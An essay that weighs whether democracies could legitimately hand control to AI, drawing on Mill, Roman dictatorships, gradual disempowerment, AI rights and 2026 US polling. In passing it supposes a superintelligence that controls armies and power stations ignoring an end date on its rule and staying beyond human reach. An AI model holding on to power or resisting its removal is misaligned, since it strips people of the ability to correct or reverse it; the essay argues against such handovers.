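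Outcomes still matter, and most people would forgive a machine that seized power for an afternoon to prevent a nuclear war, just as they would forgive a stranger who dragged them out of the way of a bus. But the stranger has to let go once the danger has passed. An emergency can justify taking control for as long as it lasts, and a handover to AI would continue long afterwards.

Amodei's "never" is too strong if it rules out giving power to anyone whom voters can't remove directly. Democracies let central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians would be tempted to cut them before elections. This gives up some popular control to get better results, but a parliament can still change a central bank's instructions or abolish it. A legislature could let an AI run the tax system on the same terms without handing over control, provided people could actually take the job back.

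### A decision nobody could take back

A majority might one day vote for a handover, which would answer the complaint that nobody had asked the public. But the vote would raise a problem like one John Stuart Mill discussed in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A people that voted to be governed forever by a machine would be doing something similar. It would also be giving up the freedom of its children, who would have no chance to vote on the matter when they grew up.

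Legislators could set an end date for an AI's control, but it would be useful only if somebody could enforce it. The Roman republic gave dictators full powers in emergencies and expected them to step down within six months, which for centuries they did. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later. By then he commanded the armies, and his opponents found no way to end his term except to kill him. A superintelligence that ran the armies and the power stations could also ignore its end date, and people presumably could not kill it.

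People could also lose the power to reverse a handover while keeping all their legal rights. Teslo borrows the term *gradual disempowerment* from researchers who study how people might slowly lose the influence that their work and place in institutions now give them. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff hospitals and fight wars, and workers who are ignored can strike. If machines did all this, elections might continue, but officials would have much less reason to care about the results. A country could test whether it could still manage without its machines, perhaps by having people run a few hospitals and courts unaided for a week every year.

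Richard Sutton's concession that change should be voluntary also counts against an arrangement that people can't leave.

### Prejudiced majorities

A majority can vote for something cruel, and successionists might say that AI is already a target. In a survey that Teslo reports, 72 per cent of Americans opposed legal rights for AI. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, this opposition may come to look like prejudice.

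Democratic majorities have denied rights to people who had no vote. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and women could not take part in the decision. Defenders of democracy usually reply that courts and constitutions should protect basic rights from majorities, and there is no reason in principle to limit this protection to humans. A legislature could forbid cruelty to AI systems that might be conscious, as many legislatures already do for animals, without giving those systems power over anyone.

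Swiss men voted again on women's suffrage in 1971 and approved it by about two to one. They could correct their earlier mistake because they still had the power to decide. If people handed control to an AI with a moral blind spot of its own, they might have no way to correct it.

Few voters know how a language model works, but much of this dispute is about how people want to live, and engineers have no special expertise in that. On technical questions, voters and their representatives can take advice, as they do about vaccines or bridges.

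### Future people and machines without a vote

Decisions about AI will affect many more people in the future than are alive now, and those future people can't vote. Voters often neglect the future even when they know better, as the public debts of many rich countries suggest. Institutions can help a little. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews whether public bodies are taking account of people not yet born and makes recommendations to them. But the commissioner has to guess what future people will want.

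This is another reason to avoid irreversible decisions. People who have to guess what their grandchildren will want do best to leave them able to choose, although waiting would harm those who need better medicine soon.

Successionists shouldn't get extra votes on behalf of artificial minds that don't exist yet. They might say that most future minds will be artificial and that their interests should count now, but whether those minds ever exist depends on the decision. A religious sect that plans to have very large families can't cast its future children's votes today. If it could, every faction would claim to speak for all the people it meant to create. Someone who thinks that creating happy machines would be a great good can still try to persuade the voters who exist.

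AI systems that already exist have a better claim to be represented, if any of them are moral patients. But giving them votes would be a bad way to do it, because if each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win any election. Courts appoint guardians to speak for small children, who have interests but can't vote, and could do the same for an AI system that somebody proposed to delete. The guardian should probably not work for the company that owns the system.

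### One country's voters

The leading AI companies are mostly American, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If everyone whose life is at stake should have a say, even a perfectly conducted American vote would leave out about 96 per cent of them. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, whose inhabitants had no vote in American elections and had to live with the fallout. A national vote to build superintelligence would put the rest of the world in a similar position.

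A national vote *against* building it would be less unfair to foreigners, because the vote would not expose them to a new danger. They might miss out on benefits, which could be a serious loss for someone in a poor country with an incurable disease. But a country still has a better claim to restrain its own companies without asking the rest of the world than to let them endanger people elsewhere.

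Ball is more sceptical that people can make such decisions collectively, whether within countries or between them. "There is no 'we' who 'decides' questions such as these," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits. He added that history "does not unfold by show of hands". Often it doesn't, and nobody voted for the industrial revolution. But voters and parliaments later decided that children should not work in its factories, and competition did not stop them. Governments can make some such decisions together through treaties. Many governments are not democracies, so treaties would represent the world badly, but they would give more people a say than leaving the decisions to a few companies.

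### Powers that governments could misuse

Anyone who fears a handover to machines also has reason to worry about giving too much power to the officials meant to prevent it. A government that can inspect every large data centre could use the information against its opponents. It might also ban private companies from building superintelligence and then build it itself. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks superintelligence isn't coming at all, says the real danger is "the technofascists". The same article notes that governments can already use AI for mass surveillance.

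Human control is not enough, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would also be a human in control, and might be worse than any machine acting on its own. The democratic argument requires that the public control whoever controls the AI. Legislators could limit an AI regulator to the largest training runs, make it publish the reasons for its decisions, let companies appeal those decisions in court, and have its powers expire unless legislators vote to renew them. They should apply the same limits to military laboratories. None of this works if the government ignores its own courts, and the case for new powers is much weaker in such a country.

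Supporters of a handover may argue that if humans abuse power, it would be safer with a benevolent machine. But humans would have to build, test and instruct that machine. In Alexander's version, the handover comes once humans have determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is aligned. Unless a legitimate public process decides when "we" are satisfied, whoever owns the computers will decide, and the handover would begin by relying on the concentrated human power it was meant to protect people from.

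### What Americans told pollsters

Support for slowing AI down is broad in the United States, but its size depends on the question. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Three of these polls took place within two weeks of one another in September:

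| Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults (±2.5 points) | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace of or speed up AI research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults (±3.5 points) | Similar choices about "powerful AI systems", but companies would stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep pace 14%, move faster 5% |
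| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults (±2.9 points) | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |

Quinnipiac found far more support for stopping than CBS had a week earlier, probably in part because its question included a reason to stop and implied that the stop would be temporary. OpenAI also halted training of its most capable models between the two polls, and that news may have changed some minds.

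None of these questions mentions superintelligence or a handover. In another survey, more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). AP-NORC also asked about the government's priorities. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times.

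The most relevant survey is by Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Sixty-five per cent opposed a world without work, while 20 per cent welcomed it. Some 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but only 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

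Teslo concludes that people are rejecting both AI that goes right and AI that goes wrong. That seems fair, although people give up nothing by pushing an imaginary button. Some who would push it might hesitate if they knew that doing so would delay a new cancer drug by ten years.

Americans also seem to worry more about losing control than about extinction. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Respondents to the first question may have been thinking of students who can't write an essay without a chatbot rather than government by machines, so their answers are only indirect evidence of their views on handing control to AI.

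It is also hard to tell from polls how much people care. In September, a group launched by Alex Bores, a Democratic former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, released a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The first finding is less impressive than it looks, since few people would side with billionaires in that comparison.

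Real votes are better evidence. In November, residents of ten states voted directly on questions about data centres. In 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts, they backed new restrictions or rejected new developments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. But campaigners had mostly talked about noise, electricity bills and the environment, so a vote against a local data centre was not necessarily a vote against superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety also warns that companies can build the centres elsewhere.

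These poll results are strong enough to refute a company's claim that the American public has agreed to a handover, but they can't authorise a ban in the public's name. People answer pollsters in a few seconds, often about something they have never considered, and don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. Pollsters can also get a different majority by changing a few words. The 2025 statement on superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for lifting the prohibition it proposes, but the signatories don't say who would measure that support or how much would be enough.

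Ireland consulted the public about abortion more carefully. From late 2016, 99 citizens chosen to resemble the population spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and then recommended changing the constitution. Parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. An assembly on superintelligence could also hear from AI developers and their critics, and weigh the medicines it might bring against the danger. Making an assembly represent the whole world would be much harder. In 2021 organisers picked 100 people by lottery from across the globe to discuss climate change, but no government had to follow their recommendations.
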